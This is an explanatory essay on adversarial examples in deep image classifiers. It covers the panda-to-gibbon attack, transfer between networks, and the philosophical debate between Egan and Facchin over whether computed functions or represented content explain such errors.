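# Mathematical and content-based explanations of adversarial errors in deep classifiers

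## Adversarial examples, their transfer between networks, and three kinds of explanation

A deep classifier is a many-layered neural network that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it although people would not. Such inputs often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools others with different architectures and weights. Researchers have known both facts since 2013 and have offered many explanations, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that none had won wide acceptance. Philosophers of cognitive science have also taken up the subject, which bears on their older dispute over whether the mathematics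 a system carries out is enough to explain what it does, or whether the explanation must also mention what its internal states represent.

### The classifier as a function

Write the input as a vector $x$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so $x$ is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network passes this list through its layers in turn. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total, for instance replacing a negative result by zero. The last layer produces one score $z_c$ for each label $c$, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

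$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's classification is the label with the largest output. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) writes this as $G(\theta, x) = \arg\max g(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. (ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research; its standard version has 1,000 labels.) Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network computes a single function that always gives the same probabilities for the same vector. Two networks with different weights generally compute different functions, even if they agree on nearly every photograph in a test set.

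Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct label $y$. A network that gives "panda" a probability of 57.7% on a picture of a panda has a loss of about 0.55, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to a list of numbers is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each number changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. To fool the trained network, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input (one rate for each of the 150,528 numbers) to adjust the input so that the loss rises.

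### What counts as an adversarial example

The formal definition has two ingredients, a limit on the size of the change and a change of label. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, state it in the usual way. An input $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example for a classifier $f$ if

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

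Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance, and the second condition becomes $f(x') = y_{\text{target}}$. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, also require the classifier to have labelled the original correctly, which excludes perturbations that correct an error.

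The subscript $p$ specifies how size is measured. The two most common measures are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one number in the list, and the L2 norm, which is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Adding 0.01 to every one of 150,528 numbers gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 3.9, while adding 0.5 to a single number gives 0.5 on both measures. A budget therefore means little without its norm and the scale of the pixel values.

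Stevinson and colleagues also impose a condition that the formula omits. The perturbation must leave the true class unchanged, meaning that a human still classifies the altered input correctly. The budget is meant to ensure this. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the phenomenon would be trivial without such a condition, since nobody would be surprised that a network changes its label for a picture that no longer resembles the original.

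### The panda and the gibbon

The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to the pixels, threw away everything except the sign of each entry, and multiplied the resulting pattern of plus and minus ones by 0.007:

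$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.007$$

When Goodfellow and colleagues added $\eta$ to the photograph, GoogLeNet labelled the sum "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. They called their technique the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backward pass through the network, and it changes each input value that has a nonzero gradient by the full L-infinity budget.

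The method only pushes the input away from "panda", and this image happened to land in "gibbon". When GoogLeNet receives the perturbation's pattern of signs by itself, its top label is "nematode", at 8.2%. The step size, 0.007, was chosen to match the smallest step of an 8-bit picture after GoogLeNet converts pixel values to real numbers. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that the perturbation was applied to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and was too small to change the 8-bit version of the photograph. Strictly, then, the adversarial panda is a different input vector that corresponds to the same picture file.

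Most later attacks repeat the step. Projected gradient descent, which Stevinson and colleagues use, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, moves the result back inside the allowed region if it has left, then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. The allowed change is also often larger than in the panda example. Wang and colleagues compare more than a hundred methods under an L-infinity limit of 16/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

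### The discovery of 2013

Christian Szegedy and colleagues had described the phenomenon a year before the panda, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest perturbation $r$ for which $f(x + r) = l$. They solved this approximately with box-constrained L-BFGS, a gradient-based optimisation method that keeps every pixel within its allowed range. The search worked reliably, and on ImageNet people could not tell the altered images from the originals by eye.

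A comparison with random noise shows that the harm from an adversarial perturbation depends more on its direction than on its size. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi highlights the results for handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 left it at 51%.

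Szegedy and colleagues then tested the altered images on networks that had not been used to make them. Some of these networks had a different number of layers or different activation functions. Others had been trained for the same kind of task on different images, and they found this case the most surprising because the two training sets had no images in common. The other networks did not always misclassify the adversarial images, but they did so far more often than they misclassified images with much heavier random noise. The separate training sets were two parts of one collection of handwritten digits, so their statistics were nearly the same. The experiment therefore showed that transfer survives a change of sample, but did not test what happens when the second network is trained on another kind of data.

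### Any wrong label, or the same one

An adversarial example is made for a source network and then tried on a target network. Much of the security literature calls these the surrogate and the victim. Suppose a perturbation makes the source network label an image $c$ when the correct label is $k$. The target network may return $k$, in which case the example has not transferred. It may also return $c$, or it may return a different wrong label, as when GoogLeNet returns "gibbon" and the target network returns "sloth". *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* makes these distinctions for attacks designed to produce $c$, and adds that on ImageNet getting the chosen label is far rarer than getting just any wrong label.

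Same-label transfer means that the target network gives the same wrong label as the source network, whether or not the attack targeted that label. Most published transfer rates do not distinguish it from transfer that produces a different wrong label. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the success rate is the fraction of adversarial images to which the target network gives any wrong label. Shalizi's notes describe the 2013 test by Szegedy and colleagues as checking whether the second network also returns $l$, but the published rates count errors of every kind. Goodfellow and colleagues did compare labels, and reported that when different models misclassify an adversarial example, they often agree on its class. The philosopher Marco Facchin goes further, and argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2021) that an input that fools one classifier is likely to fool another "in the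 exact same way".

The stronger claim, that networks agree on the wrong label, is harder to explain. For two networks to both misclassify the panda, they need only be sensitive to the same perturbation. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, two networks that both misclassified an image would give the same label about once in 999 times with a thousand labels, and once in nine with ten. Agreement well above these rates means that the networks also share something that affects which wrong label they give.

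### Three questions

People who ask for an explanation of adversarial examples may be asking any of several questions. One is why such inputs exist, given that the network labels ordinary photographs so well and yet gives a different label to an image very close to one of them. This question can be asked about a single network, such as GoogLeNet, without reference to any other classifier.

An explanation of why adversarial examples exist need not explain why they transfer between networks. Suppose they were scattered through the space of images in tiny pockets, in different places for each network. Every network would then have many adversarial examples, but hardly any would transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues used this picture, with the pockets as dense as the rational numbers among the reals, to show how odd transfer is. Gorton and Lewis likewise list existence and transfer separately among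 six phenomena that a full theory should cover.

Calling GoogLeNet's output on the altered panda a mistake requires a standard from outside the network, because the network returned exactly the value that its weights determine for that input. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) observes that the words "correctly" and "incorrectly" in the usual definition imply an oracle that knows the right label for every possible input. For photographs, people usually supply the right label, but other standards are possible. In one experiment, Stevinson and colleagues built artificial inputs from several groups of numbers and defined the right label as the group with the largest total. They could then recompute the true label after each perturbation and count only the cases in which it stayed the same while the network's output changed. Goodfellow and colleagues base their standard on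 the precision of the instrument. If a camera or file format discards every difference below a certain size, a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences that small.

### Three kinds of answer

Some explanations appeal only to the function the network computes. They use weights, gradients, the number of dimensions, and decision boundaries, which are the surfaces in input space where the top label changes. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* gives a very pure example, claiming that transfer depends solely on where the two networks' decision boundaries lie relative to the altered input. In philosophy, Frances Egan has defended function-theoretic explanation, which explains what a system does by the mathematical function it computes, as a general model for cognitive science.

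Other explanations focus on the features a network uses, meaning properties of the input that correlate with a label in the training data. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that some of these properties predict the label well in ordinary images but stop doing so after a small perturbation. On this view, adversarial errors arise from regularities in the data that classifiers use and people overlook.

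A third group of explanations appeals to what the network's states represent. Facchin includes in it a suggestion by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, also from 2019, that classifiers do not distinguish looking like a thing from looking to be that thing. A plush toy may look like a tiger to a person without looking to be one. Facchin argues from such examples that a state's content, or what it is about, helps explain these errors.

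The groups overlap, and explanations in all of them use the word "feature", though not always in the same sense. Ilyas and colleagues use it for a property of images. Stevinson and colleagues use it for a concept that a network represents as a direction in the space of its internal activity. They explain adversarial examples by superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that the directions overlap and interfere. This explanation is geometric, but they also present it as a "representation-level" mechanism. A single explanation may therefore belong to two groups, and it takes some care to identify which part of it accounts for the errors.

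### Two meanings of "attribution"

Engineers and philosophers use the word "attribution" for different things here. In engineering, feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a network's output. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) discusses which perturbations transfer, and applies one such method, integrated gradients, to networks with and without adversarial training (training on perturbed images). For the altered panda, the method would produce a map scoring each pixel by how much it contributed to the output "gibbon".

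Content attribution means saying what a state of a system represents, such as that a certain unit stands for fur or that cells in the retina represent edges. The numbers on a pixel map are not claims of this kind, and a person may hold that a unit represents fur without having scored any pixels. Interpreting a pixel map, however, can involve attributing content. *Defense That Attacks* calls the attributions of its adversarially trained networks "more semantically oriented". The method produces the scores, but calling them semantic is an interpretation that depends on an idea of what the highlighted regions mean.

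## The view that the function a system computes explains what it does

The philosopher Frances Egan bases her account of function-theoretic explanation on theories of the brain. In such explanations, she writes in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), a system exercises a cognitive capacity by computing a mathematical function in its normal environment. For example, one theory is that people grasp a cup by subtracting the position of the hand from the position of the cup and using the difference to plan the movement. Here the capacity is grasping, the function is vector subtraction, and the environment is the space around a person's body.

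Part of the appeal is that mathematicians understand subtraction independently of how the brain uses it. Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, points out that a sailor who knows the positions of the ship and a buried treasure relative to the home port can use the same subtraction to find the course to the treasure. A scientist who knows the function can also predict how the system will respond to untested inputs. Egan means this as more than a summary of behaviour. The theory of grasping says that the brain moves the hand by computing a difference, whereas the planets move as Kepler's laws describe without computing those laws.

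### From physical states to numbers

To say what it takes for a physical thing to compute a function, Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), uses two mappings and the example of a device that adds. The realization function, $f_R$, groups physical states into types that play the same causal role. In a pocket calculator, many slightly different patterns of charge count as the numeral "2". Egan calls these types vehicles. The interpretation function, $f_I$, then assigns a number to each vehicle. The device adds if, whenever vehicles $s_1$ and $s_2$ cause it to go into $s_3$,

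$$f_I(s_3) = f_I(s_1) + f_I(s_2).$$

So when the device is in the states that stand for 2 and 3, it goes into the state that stands for 5.

Vehicles need not be symbols. Egan's 2017 paper discusses a model of how the brain holds the eyes still, in which a network keeps a running total of the pulses that move the eyes. The state of the whole network, rather than any single unit, stands for the position of the eyes. Egan also allows patterns of activity in the hidden units of an artificial network to be vehicles, provided they have causal effects and someone assigns them contents. She thinks vehicles, like genes, are real regardless of what theorists say about them.

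The numbers that $f_I$ assigns are the system's mathematical contents. Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, calls them essential, because a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different computational mechanism. But in her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she sees little point in asking whether a neural structure really represents a particular vector. The assignment is justified if it captures the causal organization behind the capacity. The book compares this to measurement. An object with a mass of seven grams has no special relation to the number seven, but the scale still captures real relations among masses.

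Real devices fit their functions only approximately. Addition is defined for infinitely many numbers, but a calculator can display only so many digits. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff concludes that computational models cannot be literally true of brains because they idealize in this way. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, replies that the models are approximately true, and that if noise stopped brains from computing, it would stop laptops too.

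### Edge detection and the environment

Egan's main example from vision is David Marr's 1982 theory of how the visual system detects edges. Marr proposed that an early stage of vision computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian of the image on the retina,

$$F(x, y) = \nabla^2 (G * I)(x, y).$$

Here $I$ is the light intensity at each point, $G$ is a bell-shaped function that blurs the image slightly to remove noise, and $\nabla^2$, the Laplacian, adds the second derivatives in the two directions. For example, suppose a row of intensities is 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50 and there is no blurring. Adding the two neighbours of each of the four inner values and subtracting twice the value itself gives 0, 40, −40, 0. The sign changes where dark meets bright, and Marr's theory uses such zero-crossings to find edges.

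Egan notes that the same filter could smooth signals in an auditory system, and would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently. It helps an animal see only because of facts about the animal's surroundings, which Egan calls the ecological component of the theory. On Earth, sharp changes of intensity that show up at several scales of blurring usually come from physical boundaries, such as a change in depth or surface material. In Shimon Ullman's theory of how people see the shape of moving objects, the visual system computes the one rigid arrangement that fits three views of four points. The ecological fact there is that most objects keep their shape as they move.

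A complete theory, which Egan calls the "theory proper", also describes the algorithms, the structures they operate on and the processes that connect them. Egan holds that these, together with the function and the ecological component, are enough to explain a system's success and its occasional failures.

### Why "it represents an edge" is a gloss

Marr called the structure that his filter produces EDGE. Egan remarks that he could have called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17" without changing the theory. On her account, saying that the structure represents edges is shorthand for the ecological facts, mainly that under normal conditions it appears when there is an edge. Such talk attributes cognitive content, and Egan places it in a gloss that accompanies the theory.

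One of Egan's reasons is that theorists choose a state's content partly to suit their own purposes. A frog snaps at flies when its visual system enters a certain state, and that state correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. A biologist who studies the frog's place in its environment may say that the state represents a fly, while one who studies how the frog's eye works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan thinks the causal facts alone do not single out one answer.

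Her other argument is a thought experiment about a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states correlate with edges on Earth. A duplicate on another planet has states that correlate with shadows, because light behaves differently there, and tracking shadows helps its owner see. The two mechanisms compute the same function with the same algorithms and hardware. A textbook for both planets would need a category covering edges and shadows, "edgedows", for what the states represent, and readers on either planet would find it harder to use. Egan concludes that the word "edge" helps a local audience but is not part of what makes the mechanism work.

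She does not want scientists to stop using such words. People ask how we see what is around us, and a theory stated only in terms of Laplacians would leave them wondering whether it had answered their question. Provisionally assigned content can also guide research before anyone knows the function or the vehicles. On her view, content still causes nothing, but theorists use it to pick out a part of the causal process that interests them.

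### Success, malfunction and unusual conditions

On Egan's account, a system succeeds when it computes its usual function correctly in an environment where the ecological facts hold. It can fail because something disrupts the computation. For example, overheating or alcohol may prevent an adder in the states for 2 and 3 from entering the state for 5. Egan's own example is a hand that overshoots a cup because the motor system has miscalculated the difference vector. If the cup is 30 centimetres away and the system calculates 35, that error explains why the hand goes too far. A muscle spasm could also carry the hand past the cup, but then the calculation may have been correct. Egan adds that a purely physical description of the neurons would not show that they had miscalculated. The result counts as wrong only when the neurons' activity is mapped to subtraction, which gives 30 as the correct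 answer.

A system can also compute its usual function and still fail at its task when conditions are abnormal. In dim light, a shadow may produce the pattern of intensities that normally comes from an edge. Marr's filter computes the same function as always, but the person mistakes the shadow for an edge. The function explains the filter's output, and the ecological component explains why that output usually indicates an edge but does not here. The statement that the filter misrepresented the shadow as an edge belongs to the gloss, which classifies the filter's runs as accurate or mistaken.

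### A classifier on Egan's account

Egan's account covers artificial computers as well as brains, so it applies to GoogLeNet, the network that labelled the altered panda "gibbon". The realization function groups voltages in the hardware into patterns of bits, and the interpretation function maps those patterns to numbers. GoogLeNet's mathematical contents are the 150,528 pixel values, the intermediate values at its hidden units, and the probabilities at its output. For the altered panda, the function that GoogLeNet computes returns a list whose largest entry is in a certain position. People have attached the word "gibbon" to that position, so the word is not one of the network's mathematical contents.

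The ecological component would be the facts about photographs that explain why this function usually gives the right label. For example, among pictures like those in ImageNet, most of the arrays of numbers that the function assigns a high probability of "panda" come from photographs of pandas. A full version would include which patterns in the arrays matter and why pandas produce them, which is much harder to state than Marr's fact about edges.

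The altered panda is like the shadow in dim light, not the hand that overshoots, because GoogLeNet made no arithmetical error. Cameras do not ordinarily add a faint pattern that follows the signs of a network's gradient. When someone adds one, the regularity that normally connects GoogLeNet's outputs with the right labels breaks down.

The best argument that the function suffices is that, given the weights, the output on any altered image follows. Egan claims that the environment-neutral part of a theory is a basis for predicting and explaining what a device does in any environment, including those where it fails badly. With a trained classifier, anyone who has the weights can do this exactly. They can work out the output for the altered panda, for the panda with half the perturbation, or for the panda with every sign in the perturbation reversed. Softmax also shows how far the scores moved,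 since

$$z_{\text{gibbon}} - z_{\text{panda}} = \log \frac{p_{\text{gibbon}}}{p_{\text{panda}}}.$$

GoogLeNet gave the original photograph 57.7% for "panda", which left at most 42.3% for "gibbon", so the gibbon score was at least 0.31 lower than the panda score. It gave the altered photograph 99.3% for "gibbon", which left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the gibbon score was at least 4.95 higher. The perturbation shifted the difference between the two scores by more than 5, and an engineer can use the weights to trace that shift back through the layers to the pixels. Adding that GoogLeNet mistook the panda for a gibbon would not improve the prediction of its output.

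In this respect the case is stronger for classifiers than for brains, because scientists have to infer the function a brain computes from behaviour and anatomy. It is weaker in another respect, because Egan attributes much of a function's explanatory value to the fact that mathematicians already understand it, as they understand subtraction. Each step in GoogLeNet is that familiar, but the whole function, with its millions of weights, is not. Deriving one output from it is close to running the network, and the derivation does not extend to a second network with different weights. To explain transfer in Egan's style, one would need to find a property that the two functions share and show that it leads to the same errors.

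### One gate, two functions

All this assumes that there is a fact about which function a system computes, but alternative interpretations are easy to construct. If each state of the adder that stood for $n$ now stands for $2^n$, the same device multiplies. The states for 2 and 3 now stand for 4 and 8, and the state for 5 stands for 32, the product of 4 and 8. In her 2025 book, Egan replies to Facchin that deviant interpretations do not explain anything, because mathematical content is meant to characterize the causal organization behind the capacity in question. Reading a shopper's calculator as multiplying does not help explain why it gives the right total.

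Oron Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, answers with a case where both interpretations explain something. His *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, written for a Brains Blog discussion of the book in January 2026, describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each at a high or a low voltage. The gate's physical behaviour is the same throughout the table, and only the assignment of 1 and 0 to the voltages changes.

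| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If low is 1 and high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 gives 1 | 1, 0 gives 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 gives 1 | 0, 1 gives 0 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| | | **Function** | **OR** | **AND** |

The same gate can control a mechanical arm using input from two pressure sensors. If pressure produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, the arm moves when either sensor detects pressure, and OR explains its behaviour. If pressure instead produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, the arm moves only when both sensors detect pressure, and AND explains its behaviour. Neither interpretation is deviant, and the gate's causal organization is the same in both arrangements. Shagrir concludes that something outside the gate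 determines which function it computes, and he proposes that this is what the voltages represent, such as pressure on the left side of the arm. If he is right, and Egan is right that such content is a gloss, then the computation itself is partly a gloss. Leaving the interpretation function out of the theory would not help Egan, because mathematical content would then also become a gloss.

In the *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan denies that facts about representation are needed. The arm behaves differently in the two arrangements because the gate receives different voltages, and this is a causal fact. She finds nothing indeterminate in the gate's computational description once a theorist has specified its response to each voltage. Her reply shows that the wiring can settle whether the gate computes OR or AND without any mention of what the voltages represent. But the first three columns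 of the table list the gate's response to each voltage, and they fit OR and AND equally well. The choice between the two functions depends on the sensors and the arm, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a function-theoretic description is neutral about a mechanism's surroundings.

Some changes of interpretation hardly matter in the panda example. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and we reinterpret each state that represented brightness $v$ as representing darkness, $1 - v$. GoogLeNet then computes a different function, but two images that differed by 0.007 at a pixel still differ by 0.007, and the same physical input still leads to the same output. A logarithmic reading, however, would stretch some differences and shrink others, so a perturbation within the budget on one interpretation might exceed it on the other.

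### Vehicles, contents and the realist's question

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies doubt that Egan can treat vehicles as real and contents as a gloss. They observe that neuroscientists find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with a stimulus or behaviour, and provisionally take that stimulus or behaviour to be the content. The neuroscientists then revise vehicle and content together, and may end up with a whole population of cells where they started with one. Egan agrees in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the search proceeds this way. But she argues that the stimulus is one of the facts that help determine content, not content itself, and that a provisional attribution may lead to a discovery without becoming part of the finished theory. With classifiers, the dispute hardly arises for single units, since engineers defined them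 and can record their values. It does arise when researchers look for combinations of units that matter, because they often search for ones that correlate with something people can name, such as fur.

In the book review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Nico Orlandi (2026) questions whether mathematical content should be called content, since it amounts to a mapping between a description and a physical system. Orlandi is also unpersuaded by the argument from frogs and toads, because the fact that nobody can say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on the theorist's interests. Heemskerk's *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* likewise argues that content has a place in some theories.

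Orlandi adds that, for a realist about representation, the mapping captures the system's causal organization and predicts its behaviour because the system really does compute with vehicles that have content. For GoogLeNet, part of this success has a simpler explanation, since engineers built the hardware to do arithmetic. That does not explain why the function learned in training classifies ordinary photographs so well and the altered panda so badly. Facchin argues that mathematical contents alone cannot explain such errors.

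## The argument that adversarial errors cannot be explained without content

Facchin objects that Egan's account fails to explain the well-documented errors that deep classifiers make on adversarial examples. His paper first circulated in 2021 and appeared in *Philosophical Psychology* in November 2024. The argument does not depend on his other complaint, that nothing settles which numbers a system represents. Even if someone solved that problem, he writes, mathematical contents would still fail to explain these errors. He thinks the errors matter to cognitive science because deep classifiers are among the best models of how people classify what they see, yet adversarial examples do not normally fool people.

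### The argument in five steps

Facchin begins with Egan's own example of a hand that overshoots a cup because the motor system calculated the wrong difference vector. He points out that this explanation works because it covers a range of cases. The larger the calculated vector, the further the hand overshoots. If one component of the vector is too large, the hand goes too far in that component's direction, and if the vector is too small, the hand stops short. If the calculated vector had no regular connection with where the hand went, citing it would not explain the error.

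His argument about classifiers then runs as follows:

1. Contents explain a pattern of successes and failures only if they vary systematically with it.
2. An adversarial input that fools one classifier is likely to fool other classifiers in the same way.
3. Those classifiers have different weights, and so different mathematical contents.
4. Mathematical contents therefore do not vary with the errors, and cannot explain them.
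5. The explanations that researchers have proposed use cognitive content. Since engineers already know the function, this content is not just standing in for a mathematical description that nobody has found yet.

Facchin concludes that cognitive content is part of the explanation and not a gloss. If so, Egan's account fails her own condition that it fit the practice of cognitive scientists. He also concludes, more cautiously, that the function and the ecological component are not always enough.

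He adds that knowing the function should have allowed researchers to predict the errors. In 2013 they knew that a deep classifier computes probabilities over labels from an input vector, but adversarial examples still surprised them.

No published answer to this argument has come to light, from Egan or anyone else. Egan's 2025 book replies to Facchin about deviant interpretations, but neither Egan's summary of the book for the Brains Blog nor Orlandi's review mentions adversarial examples. An answer may appear in a symposium on the book in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences. The journal's editors requested commentaries by April 15, 2026 (*CfP for a Symposium on Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*). The objections and rejoinders below are therefore this report's own analysis, except where they are credited to someone else.

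### Numbers that vary with the mistake

Within a single network, mathematical contents vary with the errors as Facchin requires. The further a perturbation raises GoogLeNet's gibbon score above its panda score, the more confident the misclassification, much as a longer vector makes the hand overshoot the cup by more. If the correlation is missing anywhere, it must be between networks.

That is why Facchin relies on transfer. He needs different networks to make the same mistake on an image, not just any mistake. How often they do so is an empirical question, but even partial agreement would need explaining. Partial agreement might also be easier for Egan to explain, because networks with partly similar functions could be expected to share some mistakes.

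### Different weights, same mistake

Facchin counts a network's weights, biases (the constants that each unit adds), and learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights) among its mathematical contents. But Egan defines mathematical contents as the arguments and values of the function the network computes, which for a trained classifier are the image vector and the list of probabilities. The weights determine which function the network computes, and the learning rate has no role once training is over.

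Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, which multiplies the input by 3 and replaces negative results with zero, and one output unit, which multiplies the hidden unit's output by 4. An input of 2 produces 6 at the hidden unit and 24 at the output. A second network of the same design multiplies by 6 and then by 2, so the same input produces 12 and then 24. The two networks give the same output for every other input too.

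Separately trained image classifiers are not related in such a simple way, and their functions do differ. But to make the same mistake they only have to agree about the altered image. Suppose two small classifiers each take two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, and answer "panda" if their score is positive and "gibbon" if it is negative:

$$s_1 = 4a + 2b - 2.7, \qquad s_2 = a + 6b - 3.2.$$

When both pixels are 0.5, both scores are 0.3, and both classifiers answer "panda". An attacker who knows only the first classifier would darken both pixels, because both of its weights are positive. Darkening each pixel by 0.1 lowers the first score to −0.3 and the second to −0.4, so both classifiers now answer "gibbon". The classifiers have no weight or constant in common, but the attack transfers because darkening either pixel lowers both scores, which is a mathematical property of the two functions. This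 example cannot show why networks with a thousand labels would agree on the same wrong one, because classifiers with only two labels have only one way to be wrong.

Facchin allows that identical errors might go with "relevantly similar" mathematical contents instead of identical ones. This weakens his inference from different weights to the conclusion that contents and errors are unrelated. Separately trained networks could differ in their weights but still share some property that produces shared errors, such as gradients that point in similar directions. To reach his conclusion, Facchin would have to rule out every such property, and a difference in weights does not do that.

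A defender of Facchin could reply that the weights are also numbers stored in the hardware, and so should count as arguments of the function. Two networks with the same architecture would then compute the same function of weights and image, but with different weights as arguments. It is not odd for different arguments to give the same value, as when 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both give 5. The defender would still have to explain why separate training runs arrive at weights that produce the same wrong answer.

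The defender could also point to the values at the hidden units, which differ between networks just as 6 and 12 differ in the example above. But networks can make the same error without having the same intermediate values. Suppose two calculators have different circuits, but both discard everything after eight decimal places. If someone divides 1 by 3 and multiplies the result by 3, both will display 0.99999999. Their shared rule for discarding digits explains the shared error, even if their other internal values differ.

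### Knowing the kind of function and knowing the function

Facchin argues that scientists do not need to discover how deep classifiers work, because engineers build them to compute a function that they already know. Before training, though, engineers know only the kind of function, one that takes pixel values and returns a probability for each label. This description fits GoogLeNet, but it would also fit a network that nobody could fool, or one that gave "panda" a probability of 100% for every image. Nobody could therefore have predicted adversarial errors from this description alone.

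Training produces the particular function, and engineers can study it afterwards because they have the weights. Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples this way, without needing to know what any hidden unit represented. Their surprise does not show that the function fails to explain the result, because people who know a rule can still be surprised by its consequences. For example, the rule that turns $x$ into $4x(1-x)$ is simple, but applying it repeatedly to two starting values between 0 and 1 that differ by a millionth usually gives unrelated results after about twenty steps.

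Even so, having all the weights is not enough for the kind of explanation Egan describes, which relies on a familiar function. In her 2017 paper, she imagines a scientist exclaiming, "I see what it's doing . . . it's an integrator!" Nobody can name a familiar function that GoogLeNet computes. Facchin is therefore right that engineers lacked an explanation even though they had the weights. But the missing explanation may have been a useful mathematical description of the trained function. In that case, provisional talk of content could still help them find one, as Egan says it does in early research on the brain.

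In her 2020 paper, Egan also says that talk of content helps people keep track of what is happening inside the system. Facchin's claim that the function is already known would rule out only the use of such talk as a placeholder for an unfinished theory. An engineer with a complete mathematical explanation of the panda case might still say that GoogLeNet "saw a gibbon", because other people would understand at once what went wrong.

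### Do the proposed explanations need content?

Facchin gives two examples of explanations that use cognitive content, and says they may not be the best available. Such examples are some evidence against Egan's account, because she claims to describe what cognitive scientists do. But she expects scientists to talk about content, so Facchin also has to show that their explanations would fail without it.

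One example is Zhou and Firestone's suggestion that networks confuse looking like a thing with looking to be that thing. This explanation does rely on how things appear to the network. The other example is the account by Ilyas and colleagues, which is based on properties of images that predict a label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Facchin grants that they define these properties mathematically, but he thinks the account still relies implicitly on cognitive content. This is partly because people decide which images count as similar, and he thinks they do so according to how they represent things.

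Human judgements of similarity help set the limit on a perturbation, and so help define what an adversarial example is. They are therefore part of what researchers want to explain, but that does not mean the explanation must mention them. Egan drew a similar distinction in the comments on her Brains Blog summary. A reader argued that theorists already rely on an interpretation when they choose a cognitive capacity to study. Egan agreed that theorists first describe the capacity in terms of representation, but denied that their explanation must therefore use the same terms.

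### What different training sets have in common

Facchin considers the reply that the ecological component might explain adversarial errors, but he finds it hard to see what that component could be. A classifier has access to the world only through its input data. Yet when Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on different images, adversarial examples still transferred between them. Facchin infers that changing the training set does not appear to change how classifiers respond to adversarial examples.

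But the ecological component consists of general facts about an environment, and many different samples can reflect the same facts. Two people who grew up in different towns have seen different objects, but in both towns sharp changes in brightness usually came from physical boundaries. Both training sets in the 2013 experiment came from one collection of handwritten digits, so the sample changed while the environment stayed the same. Many of the errors also stayed the same, as an ecological explanation would predict.

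A better test would change the environment. For example, researchers could train one network on ordinary photographs and another on photographs in which the fine textures of pandas and gibbons had been swapped. If both networks learned to rely on texture, a perturbation that adds gibbon texture should push the first towards "gibbon" and the second towards "panda". If both made the same mistakes anyway, Facchin's case against the ecological explanation would be much stronger.

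### Patterns within a system and between systems

Facchin also asks whether mathematical contents could explain in some other way. Some philosophers think that a state's content explains by causing behaviour, but Egan cannot say this, because she denies that content has causal powers. Others, following Daniel Dennett, think that talking about content lets us see patterns we would otherwise miss. For example, someone who wants a window open may say so, send an email or make a gesture. These have little in common physically, and the best explanation of why they all lead another person to open the window is that they mean the same thing.

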